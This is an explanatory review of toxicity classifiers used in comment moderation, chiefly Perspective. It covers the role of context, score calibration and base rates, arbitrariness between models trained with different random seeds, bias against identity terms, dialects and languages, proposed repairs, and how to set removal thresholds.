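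People who see the same context can also draw opposite conclusions from it. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023) asked annotators to judge Reddit comments that moderators had removed, and showed some of them the title and image of the post that each comment answered. With this context, the share of comments that a majority called toxic rose from 27% to 35% among left-leaning annotators and from 23% to 31% among those in the political centre, but fell from 10% to 5% among right-leaning annotators. In a separate experiment with women and men, both groups called more comments toxic with context, but agreement between annotators (kappa) fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Different people worked with and without context, and only three from each group judged each comment, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the results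 count against the idea that context reveals a comment's true label.

### Giving the context to the model

Classifiers may not benefit from seeing the conversation, even when annotators use it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of providing it and found no evidence of improvement. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that performance fell when Menini and colleagues attached the earlier tweets, and concludes that naively adding a lot of context can do more harm than good.

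Part of the reason is that context changes few labels. If it changes one in twenty, even a model that uses it perfectly can gain at most five percentage points in accuracy, and the extra text can easily cause as many new errors on the other nineteen. Xenos and colleagues found this pattern when they added the previous post to the text they sent to Perspective. The addition made no visible difference across all posts, but it reduced the error on posts where context had changed the share of annotators who objected by at least 20 percentage points. The average pair of posts was about 125 words long, well over Perspective's 501-character limit. If that limit already applied then, part of the text never affected the score.

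How a model receives the context also matters. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* adapts a method by Bourgeade and colleagues that processes the context separately before combining it with the tweet. This generally worked better than joining the two texts. In *Context Matters*, Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) report substantial improvements in detecting abusive replies from adding features of the parent tweet, including information about accounts. But account information may help a model for reasons that have little to do with what a reply means, and a site that uses it risks judging people by whom they talk to.

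Yue also tested Haiku, a language model that can process a whole exchange, on this task. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku's errors on comments containing "you" made conversations seem to grow more toxic by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply. Under the annotators' labels, toxicity fell by 0.12 points per level. Showing Haiku the parent comment increased the distortion among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level.

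Showing the parent comment had opposite effects on annotators and language models. By the votes of annotators who saw no context, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.48 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to an acceptable one. The ratio rose to 3.36 when annotators saw the parent comment, but adding that comment lowered the ratio for every language model that Yue tested.

The more practical approach is to look up the context only when it is likely to matter. Xenos and colleagues trained a BERT-based model to predict, from a comment alone, how much the previous post would change annotators' votes. The model had an AUC of about 0.80 for identifying context-sensitive comments. A site could use such a model to decide when a moderator should open the thread. It could also help builders find context-sensitive comments to label, which are otherwise as hard to collect by random sampling as abusive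 ones.

Labelling in context is difficult because annotators may not read long conversations. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the conversation in early trials, the workers tended to ignore all of it. They then showed workers only the previous comment and the title, and asked whether the previous comment was more or less toxic than the one being labelled, which forced the workers to read it. *ToxiREX* cuts Reddit threads into chains of about five comments because having annotators read dozens was considered impractical.

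### What does a score of 0.9 mean?

The meaning of a score depends first on the training labels. Wulczyn and colleagues explain that if the model learned from vote shares, a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten annotators would object. If it learned from majority labels, the same score means that a majority, perhaps a narrow one, is 90% likely to object. In both cases, the score is a likelihood and not a measure of severity.

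Either reading also requires the score to be calibrated, which training doesn't guarantee. A model is calibrated if, among comments scored 0.7, about 70% are toxic under the gold label, and likewise for other scores. A newsroom could check this by having people label 200 of its own comments with scores close to 0.7. If 140 are toxic, the model is calibrated at that score. If only 60 are, the newsroom should read 0.7 as 0.3.

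A builder can correct such errors without retraining the model. One method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the rate of toxic comments observed near that score, without ever moving a higher-scored comment below a lower-scored one. The ranking, and therefore the AUC, barely changes, but the scores become much more useful. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) applies this correction to Jigsaw's Wikipedia attack classifier and uses cross-entropy to estimate how many human raters the classifier is equivalent to. The
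 classifier was equivalent to 4.24 raters before calibration and 7.63 after it, although the confidence intervals were wide.

A score is calibrated only for a particular mix of toxic and non-toxic comments. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's documentation says that Perspective's scores are normalised against a dataset in which half the comments are toxic, a much higher share than in any ordinary comment section. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity under that even split, it would mean about a 16% chance on a site where 2% of comments are toxic, assuming that toxic and non-toxic comments there each received the same range of scores as in the dataset.

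The easiest way to adjust the score is to use odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

1. A probability of 0.9 is equal to odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Under an even split the starting odds are 1, so this score must be nine times as common among toxic comments as among acceptable ones.
2. On the site, the odds before anyone looks at the score are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204.
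3. Multiplying the two gives 9 × 0.0204 = 0.184.
4. Converting back to a probability gives 0.184/1.184 = 0.155, or about 16%.

Counting comments gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 comments on the site, 200 are toxic and 9,800 are acceptable. If 9% of the toxic comments and 1% of the acceptable ones score about 0.9, then 18 toxic comments and 98 acceptable ones get that score, so about 16% of the comments with that score (18 of 116) are toxic. Most of them are acceptable because the site has far more acceptable comments, even though each is much less likely to score about 0.9.

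The table shows the same calculation for other scores and sites. The first base rate is close to that of Wikipedia's discussion pages, and the last is close to that of Civil Comments.

| Score under an even split | 1% of comments toxic | 2% toxic | 8% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 8% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 16% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 67% | 90% |

On the site where 2% of comments are toxic, a comment must score 0.98 to have an even chance of being toxic. These percentages apply to comments with exactly the given score. If the site flags every comment that scores 0.9 or higher, precision will be better than 16% because some flagged comments will score above 0.9.

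The calculation also assumes that the site's toxic and acceptable comments each resemble those in the balanced dataset. If the site's users constantly swear at each other in fun, a comment with a high score is even less likely to be toxic than the table suggests. Hartmann and colleagues doubt that Perspective's scores were calibrated in the first place, so a site should treat the table as a warning and label a sample of its own comments to find out what its scores mean. Sites that only use scores to order a queue can skip this, because the adjustment doesn't change the order.

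Perspective's other published interpretation, that 0.8 means eight in ten people would find a comment toxic, is hard to reconcile with training on an even split of toxic and non-toxic comments. The share of readers who object to a comment doesn't depend on how many other comments on the site are toxic. But a model can only estimate that share from similar comments in its training data, and if the builder has added many toxic ones, the estimate for an ambiguous comment will tend to be too high.

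### Equally accurate models, different verdicts

Retraining a model with the same data, labels and architecture could change how it classifies a comment. Fine-tuning starts from partly random values that depend on a number called the random seed, and nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of seed matters in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*.

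They repeated the fine-tuning of two popular open classifiers based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, changing only the random seed. They trained the first, ToxiGen-RoBERTa, 40 times and kept the 35 models whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from the original's. They trained the second, which uses Jigsaw's data, 20 times and kept 18. Then they ran all the models on four collections of toxic and acceptable statements and measured disagreement in two ways.

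| | ToxiGen models (35) | Jigsaw-data models (18) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements on which at least two models disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two models | 8.4% | 6.9% |

Gomez and colleagues emphasise the first row and say that about a third of decisions are arbitrary. But this figure can only go up as researchers add models, because a decision counts as arbitrary if even one of the 35 models differs from the rest. That may also explain part of the difference between the two columns. The second row is more relevant to someone whose comment a site has removed, since it estimates the chance that one other equally good model would have decided differently. For the statements on which the ToxiGen models disagreed, the average disagreement corresponds to a split of about 5 models against 30.

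The test collections were also deliberately difficult, with many implicit insults and statements that people wrote to fool classifiers. The models would presumably disagree less on ordinary comments, since most are plainly harmless. Still, some of the disagreement is hard to excuse, because the models conflicted even on statements that every human annotator had judged the same way, though less often than on statements that had divided annotators. The models trained on Jigsaw's data disagreed about racist statements more than twice as often as about statements attacking women or men.

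Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin. They argue that a restriction on speech must follow from a rule, and that a random decision violates fair procedure even if it is correct, so they think the size of the figure doesn't matter. They would not consider the same amount of conflict a violation of procedure or of free expression if it came from clear and explainable differences in judgement.

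Human moderation also depends on chance, because whether a comment stays up can depend on which moderator is on duty. People disagree at least as much as these models do. Two annotators disagreed on about 8% of posts in the study by Xenos and colleagues, 14% of tweets in the study by Menini and colleagues, and more than a third of comments in the study by Madhyastha and colleagues. The material differs too much for a strict comparison, but nothing here suggests that decisions would depend less on chance if one moderator replaced the model, which at least gives the same text the same score every time.

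That consistency has a drawback, though. A writer whose comment is removed by one human moderator may have a similar comment approved by another. A trained model repeats the same arbitrary choice, so someone whose usual way of talking it marks as toxic will be flagged every time, on every site that uses the model. With a service as widely used as Perspective, that could include much of the web's news comment sections. A moderator can also explain a decision and reconsider it after an appeal, whereas the only explanation for these conflicts between models is the random seed used in training.

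Chance alone doesn't make a removal unfair, since somebody has to decide borderline cases and reasonable judges would differ on them. A removal becomes unfair when a site treats the outcome as fact, punishes the writer and offers no appeal. Gomez and colleagues recommend that companies report how often equally accurate models disagree, along with their accuracy, and that people review some kinds of content. They also point to earlier research that takes a majority vote among several models. A site could train five models with different random seeds, act automatically only when all five agree, and send the rest to a moderator. This would take about five times as much computing, which is practical for a small BERT-type classifier but much less so for a large language model.

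## Why do classifiers misjudge some groups and languages, and which repairs work?

Some classifier errors repeatedly affect the same people, unlike chance disagreements between equally good models, which can affect any writer. The standard example is the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier gave it an unreasonably high score.

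They traced the error to the 127,820 Wikipedia comments in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, then more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic:

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

The same calculation gives 38% for "homosexual" and 11% for "black", which is hardly above average.

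When training data contains too few harmless sentences like "I am a gay man", a model can reduce its loss by treating the word "gay" itself as a sign of toxicity. This can happen even if annotators label every comment correctly, because the error comes from which comments were sampled.

On a site that removes high-scoring comments, this error makes it harder to have discussions that use the word "gay". But Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

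### Adding harmless text

Dixon and colleagues tried to repair the model by adding harmless examples of identity terms that were unusually common in toxic comments. They chose these terms from a list of 51 that they had compiled by hand. For each one, they added passages from Wikipedia articles until the toxic share of texts containing the term matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were.

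The repair took only 4,620 passages. By the rough arithmetic above, "gay" alone needed about 3,200 of them.

To test the result, the researchers inserted identity terms into sentence templates to make 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For example, "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless, and "I hate all [term]" is toxic. They also trained a control model with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages to check whether any extra text would have helped. They trained each model ten times.

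| | Original model | Random text added | Harmless identity text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on the templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Total gap in false positive rates | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Total gap in false negative rates | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

The last two rows show the sum of the gaps between each term's error rate and the rate for all terms together. A total of 74 is more than 51 terms could produce in one model, so it presumably covers all ten training runs. If so, the false positive rate for an average term differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the repair and about 10 after it. The repair removed a little under a third of the unevenness, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

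The test was easy, though, because its sentences were very simple and its identity terms came from the same list that guided the repair.

Dixon and colleagues chose that list themselves, and their only stated criterion was that the terms are common. The terms shown in the paper cover sexuality, gender, religion, ethnicity, nationality, age and some disabilities. They don't include terms for social class, such as "working-class" or "homeless", or the terms "immigrant" and "refugee". If most comments that mention homeless people insult them, a model can learn to treat "homeless" as toxic in the same way, and neither the repair nor the test would reveal it. The researchers hoped to find affected terms automatically in future work.

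### Measuring the error group by group

A model can fail a group in different ways, which a single number may not show. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed three versions of the AUC, the probability that a toxic comment scores above an acceptable one. Each version separates comments that mention a group from all other comments, which they call the background.

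- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and non-toxic comments that mention the group. A low value means that the model can't tell abuse from ordinary conversation about the group.
- **Background-positive, subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC** compares toxic background comments with non-toxic comments that mention the group. If it is low, harmless comments about the group often score higher than real abuse elsewhere, which leads to false positives.
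- **Background-negative, subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC** compares non-toxic background comments with toxic comments that mention the group. A low value means that abuse involving the group scores too low, which leads to false negatives.

Here are some invented scores for eight comments:

| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| Mentions the group | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.95 |

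The BPSN AUC is the share of pairs in which a toxic background comment (0.6 or 0.9) scores higher than a non-toxic group comment (0.2 or 0.7). This is true of every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the BPSN AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. The other two measures are both 1, because every toxic comment that mentions the group scores above every non-toxic comment in either row.

This model separates abuse from ordinary conversation perfectly within the group, but it scores one of the group's harmless comments at 0.7, above a toxic background comment at 0.6. No single threshold can classify both correctly, because any threshold low enough to flag the toxic comment also flags the harmless one.

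Borkan and colleagues added two measures that detect smaller shifts in scores. On the templates, harmless sentences containing "bisexual", "queer" or "black" scored higher than other harmless sentences, but rarely higher than toxic ones. The shift would matter mainly on a site with a low threshold for flagging comments.

They then compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had built using Dixon's repair. On the templates, the first version had a low BPSN AUC for "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian", and the sixth did considerably better. For a more realistic test, they used the identity labels in Civil Comments. On comments under 100 characters, the first version gave harmless and toxic comments about gay people almost the same range of scores. The sixth version improved on this and on the results for most other groups, but not for Black or Asian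 people, about whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text.

The repair made much less difference across comments of all lengths. It may not have worked on longer comments, but they also showed less bias to begin with. So the added text helped on new data, but mainly on short comments and only for the groups Jigsaw had chosen. The list of identities behind those labels left out class, so the new test couldn't show whether the model treated poor people unfairly.

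### Dialect and reclaimed words

Correcting how a classifier treats identity terms does not help people whose ordinary speech resembles abuse. In 2019, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African-American English, a score of 0.95. This example comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets.

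The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and trained a classifier on each collection. One classifier labeled 46% of the non-offensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the variety more typical of white users. It also labeled 7.9% of the offensive or hateful tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in African-American English.

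The 46% probably overstates the problem for everyday tweets, because the collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database. On a much broader sample, the same classifier gave tweets in African-American English an average 39% probability of being offensive, against 19% for tweets in white-aligned English. This comparison assumes that tweets in the two dialects are offensive equally often, which the researchers state but did not test. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

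The evidence about Perspective itself is more mixed. In December 2018, its scores correlated with African-American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections. In random samples of tweets, they correlated at only 0.06 with the dialect and 0.04 with the author being African American. Dialect therefore explained less than 1% of the variation in scores on ordinary tweets, although a writer who regularly uses a word that Perspective scores as toxic would still be flagged regularly.

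Sap and colleagues also tested a repair at the labelling stage. They asked crowd workers whether tweets could offend anyone, and told some of them the tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. For tweets in African-American English, telling workers the dialect lowered the share of "yes" answers from 42.5% to 33.1%, and telling them the race lowered it to 30.1%. Telling workers the race also lowered the share who were offended themselves from 26.9% to 18.0%, but telling them the dialect had no significant effect on that share.

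These workers were also told that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so the drop may show only that they followed instructions, not that they came to understand the dialect. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The method also requires software to guess a writer's dialect or race, which it will sometimes get wrong. The experiment shows that dialect-aware labelling changes the labels, but the study did not train a classifier on them to test whether its scores improve.

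Drag queens pose a similar problem because they often insult each other affectionately. Linguists call this "mock impoliteness", and LGBTQ people use it partly to cope with hostility. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran drag queens' tweets through Perspective. A filter that ignores the purpose of these insults can silence the people it was meant to protect.

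More sentences like "I am a gay man" in the training data would not help with friendly insults, because the insults themselves raise the score. A builder would need examples of such insults, and even then the same words could be abuse from a stranger. As Hartmann and colleagues note in their review of Perspective, the documentation for the open classifier Detoxify warns that the classifier scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

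### An audit of five commercial services

The results so far describe versions of Perspective that Jigsaw replaced years ago. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) ran a broader and more recent test for *Lost in Moderation*, sending about five million queries to five moderation services between March and August 2024. The providers may have changed their models since.

The table shows error rates on two collections, each about half toxic. The toxic comments in Civil Comments are mostly explicit abuse, while many posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus express stereotypes without openly insulting anyone.

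| Service | Civil Comments: acceptable but flagged | Civil Comments: toxic but missed | Social Bias: acceptable but flagged | Social Bias: toxic but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Perspective had an advantage on Civil Comments because Jigsaw, its developer, had labelled that dataset. On the other collection, it missed more than half of the toxic posts and still flagged more than a fifth of the acceptable ones. Google's separate commercial service caught nearly all the toxic news comments but also flagged most of the acceptable ones.

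All five services missed more hateful content when the hatred was implicit. On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written sentences about minorities, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Its AUC was 0.83, so it usually ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones. Google instead flagged too many sentences, including 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, of which only 200 were toxic.

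To isolate the effect of identity terms, Hartmann and colleagues replaced the name of a minority group with that of a majority group and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The versions with the minority term usually scored higher for toxicity on average. The average difference was largest for "gay", at 0.24. These results came about seven years after Jigsaw had described the problem and published a repair. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased on this test. Terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than the majority terms.

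The researchers also read samples of the services' errors. Neutral sentences in which an identity term had apparently triggered the flag made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 20% of Amazon's and 6% of Perspective's. Perspective's low share suggests that Jigsaw's repair may have helped, though Jigsaw had also changed the model's architecture in the meantime. Reclaimed slurs and other reappropriated language accounted for 10% of OpenAI's false positives and none of Perspective's. These are shares of each service's false positives, so they don't measure how often a service flags such language.

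Some of Perspective's apparent false positives may have been mislabeled, since the researchers thought 13% of them were hateful.

When the services missed hateful text, the cause often seemed to be pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health". The services were also less reliable when writers replaced a group's usual name with a less familiar one. A classifier that relies on identity terms can therefore flag a gay man's description of himself and miss hateful text that avoids those terms.

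*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the live-streaming platform Twitch, found that its moderation tool, AutoMod, relied heavily on slurs to detect hate. The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments through AutoMod in the chats of their own test accounts. On some datasets, AutoMod missed up to 94% of the hateful messages. When the researchers added slurs to those messages, it removed all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people. The 94% and 89.5% figures are the worst results across the datasets, not averages.

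Switching to a language model doesn't settle how to treat words that name or insult a group. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including Perspective, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The same sentence could receive very different scores, and the size of the difference depended on the group. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence that praised the group, while other systems gave more weight to the positive message. Newer models have replaced several of these systems, so the ranking is out of date, but switching systems may still change which groups a site over-flags.

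Such measurements remain scarce. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies published from 2017 to 2025. Only 35.7% of them fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, though studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

### Why did German score higher?

A classifier may score German tweets higher than Italian ones because it is biased or because the German tweets really are ruder. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to tell these explanations apart. The study began with a random sample of tweets from 2018 to 2021, in which the median Perspective score was 0.075 for tweets from German-speaking countries and 0.023 for tweets from other European countries.

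They then machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions, which kept the content the same apart from any changes in translation. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English.

Machine translation might have softened the insults, so the researchers also translated Italian tweets into English. The Italian scores barely changed, whereas in a sample of 10,000 German tweets the original typically scored 0.085 higher than its translation. When the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. It is hard to attribute that difference to ruder German users, because the tweets were originally written in Italian.

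Summaries from German Wikipedia also scored higher than English ones, which makes Twitter's users an unlikely cause. A few exact values accounted for more than 10% of all German scores, while scores in other languages were spread smoothly. This looks more like a technical fault than a prejudice in the training labels. Umlauts weren't responsible, because German tweets without them showed the same pattern. The researchers never found the cause and couldn't investigate further without access to the model.

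A median score of 0.132 is still far below any normal threshold, so most German tweets would have stayed up. But Nogara and colleagues calculate that at a threshold of 0.7, a site would have removed about ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. The median increase across all the thresholds they tried was 430%.

They also report that the bias was larger for tweets with higher German scores, with a correlation of 0.9 between the score and the gap. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because tweets picked for a high German score will tend to have a lower English score even if the only error in both scores is random. Some of the correlation would therefore appear without any bias.

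The scores date from 2022 and 2023, so a German site can't assume they describe the model in its final year. A site that moves to a new classifier can run the same test by translating a few thousand of its own comments.

In Hindi, Perspective has made the opposite error and underrated abuse. Ghosh and colleagues (2021), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, found that it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A site that blocked comments scoring above 0.8 would have stopped the English insult and published the Hindi one. One word can't show how the model handled Hindi in general, and Jigsaw introduced a new multilingual model the following year. Still, an average across languages can mislead, because too many flags in German and too few in Hindi could partly cancel out.

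### Other repairs

Of the repairs discussed here, added text has the best record, because Borkan and colleagues tested it on real comments with a model that websites used. The other repairs have either less evidence or clearer drawbacks.

**Reweighting** gives some of the existing comments more weight during training. In Dixon's data, about 270 harmless comments contained "gay" by the estimate above. Each would have to count about 13 times for the toxic share of comments containing the word to fall to 9.6%. Reweighting requires no new text or labelling, but it also adds no variety. If most of those 270 comments were about marriage law, the model might learn that "gay" is harmless in legal discussions and still flag "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues didn't test reweighting, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have worked as well on new comments.

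A builder can also hide identity terms from the model. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of classifiers that label "Some people are gay" toxic but "Some people are straight" non-toxic. One of their three remedies, "blindness", replaces identity terms with the same placeholder, so the model must give both sentences the same score. But it must then also give "white power" and "gay power" the same score, although only the first is a racist slogan.

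Research listed by Jigsaw shows that the usual techniques for removing bias from word vectors can increase the bias of a classifier built on those vectors. Another paper on Jigsaw's list found that small models trained to imitate large language models often have hidden flaws, especially bias related to identity. A builder who shrinks a model to save money should therefore repeat the tests for each group, even if overall accuracy has barely changed.

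**Separate models** for different groups of annotators gave mixed results in Goyal's experiment. The case seems stronger in principle for languages, because a German model can't inherit a fault from a multilingual one, but the measured gain was small. Nogara and colleagues cite a classifier that Wich and colleagues built for German Telegram messages, which reached an F1 of 0.548, compared with 0.535 for Perspective. The comparison used the kind of messages that classifier was built for, so it is weak evidence about German news comments. Each additional language also needs its own labelled data and annotators who speak it, which a small publisher may be unable to afford.

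## Where should the threshold be set, and who sets it?

An inflated score for a German tweet or a comment containing the word "gay" affects the writer only if it lifts the comment over a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more acceptable ones, so no threshold removes both kinds of error. A site has to choose which errors it would rather make, based on how bad it considers each kind.

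Suppose a comment has a probability p of being toxic. If the site removes it, the removal is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If the site leaves the comment up, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Removal is the cheaper choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

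p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful removal. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, and if a wrongful removal is three times as bad, it is 0.75.

How bad each kind of error is remains a value judgement. A site can't work out from a test set how many deleted jokes are as bad as one published threat, and the person who was threatened will probably give a different answer from the person whose joke was deleted. The harm also depends on the action the site takes. A needless warning wastes a few seconds of a writer's time, while a needless ban can lose them their account, so the same site can sensibly warn at 0.3 and ban at 0.95. A missed threat is usually worse than a missed insult, which is a reason to set a lower threshold for the threat attribute.

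The rule also gives each error the same weight, regardless of how many others affect the same person. A hundred wrongful removals spread over a hundred people are an annoyance, but a few drag queens who receive all hundred may stop posting.

A threshold reflects the intended trade-off between wrongful removals and misses only if the scores are calibrated. A newsroom that removes every comment scored above 0.8 may think it is treating a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a miss. But if the score assumes an even split of toxic and acceptable comments, and only 2% of the newsroom's comments are toxic, then a comment scored 0.8 has about an 8% chance of being toxic. The newsroom is then acting as if a miss were about twelve times as bad as a wrongful removal. To get the policy it wanted, it would have to set the threshold at about 0.995.

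### A million comments

Suppose a site receives a million comments, of which 2% are toxic, and its classifier catches 80% of the toxic comments (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones (its false positive rate). It flags 16,000 of the 20,000 toxic comments and 49,000 of the 980,000 acceptable ones. Although a false positive rate of 5% sounds low, only about 25% of the flagged comments are toxic (its precision).

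Raising the threshold changes all of these numbers. The error rates for the higher thresholds below are also made up.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Toxic, flagged | Toxic, missed | Acceptable, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 5% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 49,000 | 25% |
| Middle | 50% | 0.5% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,900 | 67% |
| High | 25% | 0.05% | 5,000 | 15,000 | 490 | 91% |

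Suppose the site removes every comment it flags, and counts a wrongful removal as 1 and a miss as 3. The weighted error total is then 61,000 at the low threshold, 34,900 at the middle one and 45,490 at the high one. Removing nothing would give a total of 60,000, because the site would miss all 20,000 toxic comments. So even a site that counts a miss as three times as bad as a wrongful removal would do slightly better with no classifier than with automatic removal at the low threshold.

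With the costs reversed, the high threshold has the lowest cost, at 16,470. The middle threshold costs 24,700, more than the 20,000 for doing nothing.

### Two thresholds with a moderator in between

A site with moderators can use two thresholds. It automatically removes comments that score above the upper one, leaves up those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a moderator.

With the high and low thresholds from the table, the site would remove 5,490 comments automatically, 490 of them wrongly. Moderators would review 59,510 comments and find 11,000 toxic ones. At The New York Times in 2017, each moderator reviewed about 850 comments a day. At that pace, one person would need 70 working days. If the site used the middle threshold as its lower limit, moderators would review only 9,410 comments, which would take one person 11 days, and find 5,000 toxic ones. Of the 50,100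 additional comments reviewed with the low threshold, 6,000, or about one in eight, would be toxic.

The cost rule extends to this case. Let a review cost c, and assume for now that moderators never make mistakes. Review is cheaper than leaving a comment up if p × C_FN is more than c, and cheaper than removing it if (1 − p) × C_FP is more than c. Moderators should therefore see the comments for which p lies between

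c / C_FN and 1 − c / C_FP

If a review counts as a loss of 1, a miss as 10 and a wrongful removal as 20, moderators should see every post scored between 0.1 and 0.95. If a review counts as 4, the range shrinks to 0.4 to 0.8. Real moderators make mistakes, which makes review less valuable and narrows the range further.

A site short of moderators leaves more comments up unread and removes more automatically, even if its view of what is acceptable hasn't changed.

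### The numbers that come with the software

Few sites work through these sums. They install software that already contains a number.

Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a page from its documentation, describes what happens after a writer is warned that a comment scored above the default threshold of 0.8. If the reworded comment scores below the threshold, it appears normally. If it still scores above, Coral holds it in a queue, where a moderator sees the score and decides whether to publish it. This is fairly gentle, since a false positive delays the comment rather than deleting it. But Coral uses the same threshold for warning a writer and for holding a comment, even though a mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken hold. The cost rule would therefore put the threshold for warnings well below the one for holds.

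Discourse, which makes forum software, suggests a threshold of about 0.85 in its Perspective plugin for warning a writer and above 0.9 for flagging a submitted post to moderators. It describes the default thresholds as "reasonably high", but an affectionate "love you man" with a swear word in it still crosses them under the standard toxicity model. The same message does not cross them under the severe toxicity model, for which Discourse considers 0.7 reasonable.

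Discourse also tells forum owners that a score of 1 means "extremely toxic", which confuses likelihood with severity. It suggests that they experiment with Perspective's online demo to get a sense of thresholds, but scoring a few sentences there can't show how often a threshold would be wrong on the forum's own posts.

A user of the open classifier Detoxify asked its maintainers whether to count any score above 0 as toxic or to use 0.7, which the user gave as Perspective's figure for social scientists. They replied that 0.7 sounded like a good starting point, though the threshold would vary with the use and with the tolerance for each kind of error. The threshold should vary in this way, but 0.7 comes from a different model and may not mark the same comments in Detoxify.

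Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers turned Perspective's scores into yes-or-no labels using ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting them. Other researchers then trained and tested models on those labels. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the field's working definition of toxicity narrowed to one system's cutoff.

Something similar could happen to newsrooms. By 2022, more than 100 of them used Coral, including The Washington Post and Der Spiegel, according to Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. Coral doesn't report how many have changed the default threshold. If most haven't, a software company that never read their comments has chosen the threshold for most of them. The same threshold would also be more cautious at some sites than at others, because what a score of 0.8 means depends on each site's base rate. Moderation could also change while the setting stays the same,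 since Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update.

A small newsroom has good reason to keep the default threshold, because it has no labelled comments from which to work out a better one. A default based on workload might be more useful. Moderators could enter how many comments they can review in a day, and the software would set the threshold to flag that many. This works even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as they rank the comments sensibly. Readers could also set their own thresholds, as they could with Tune, but somebody still has to choose the initial setting.

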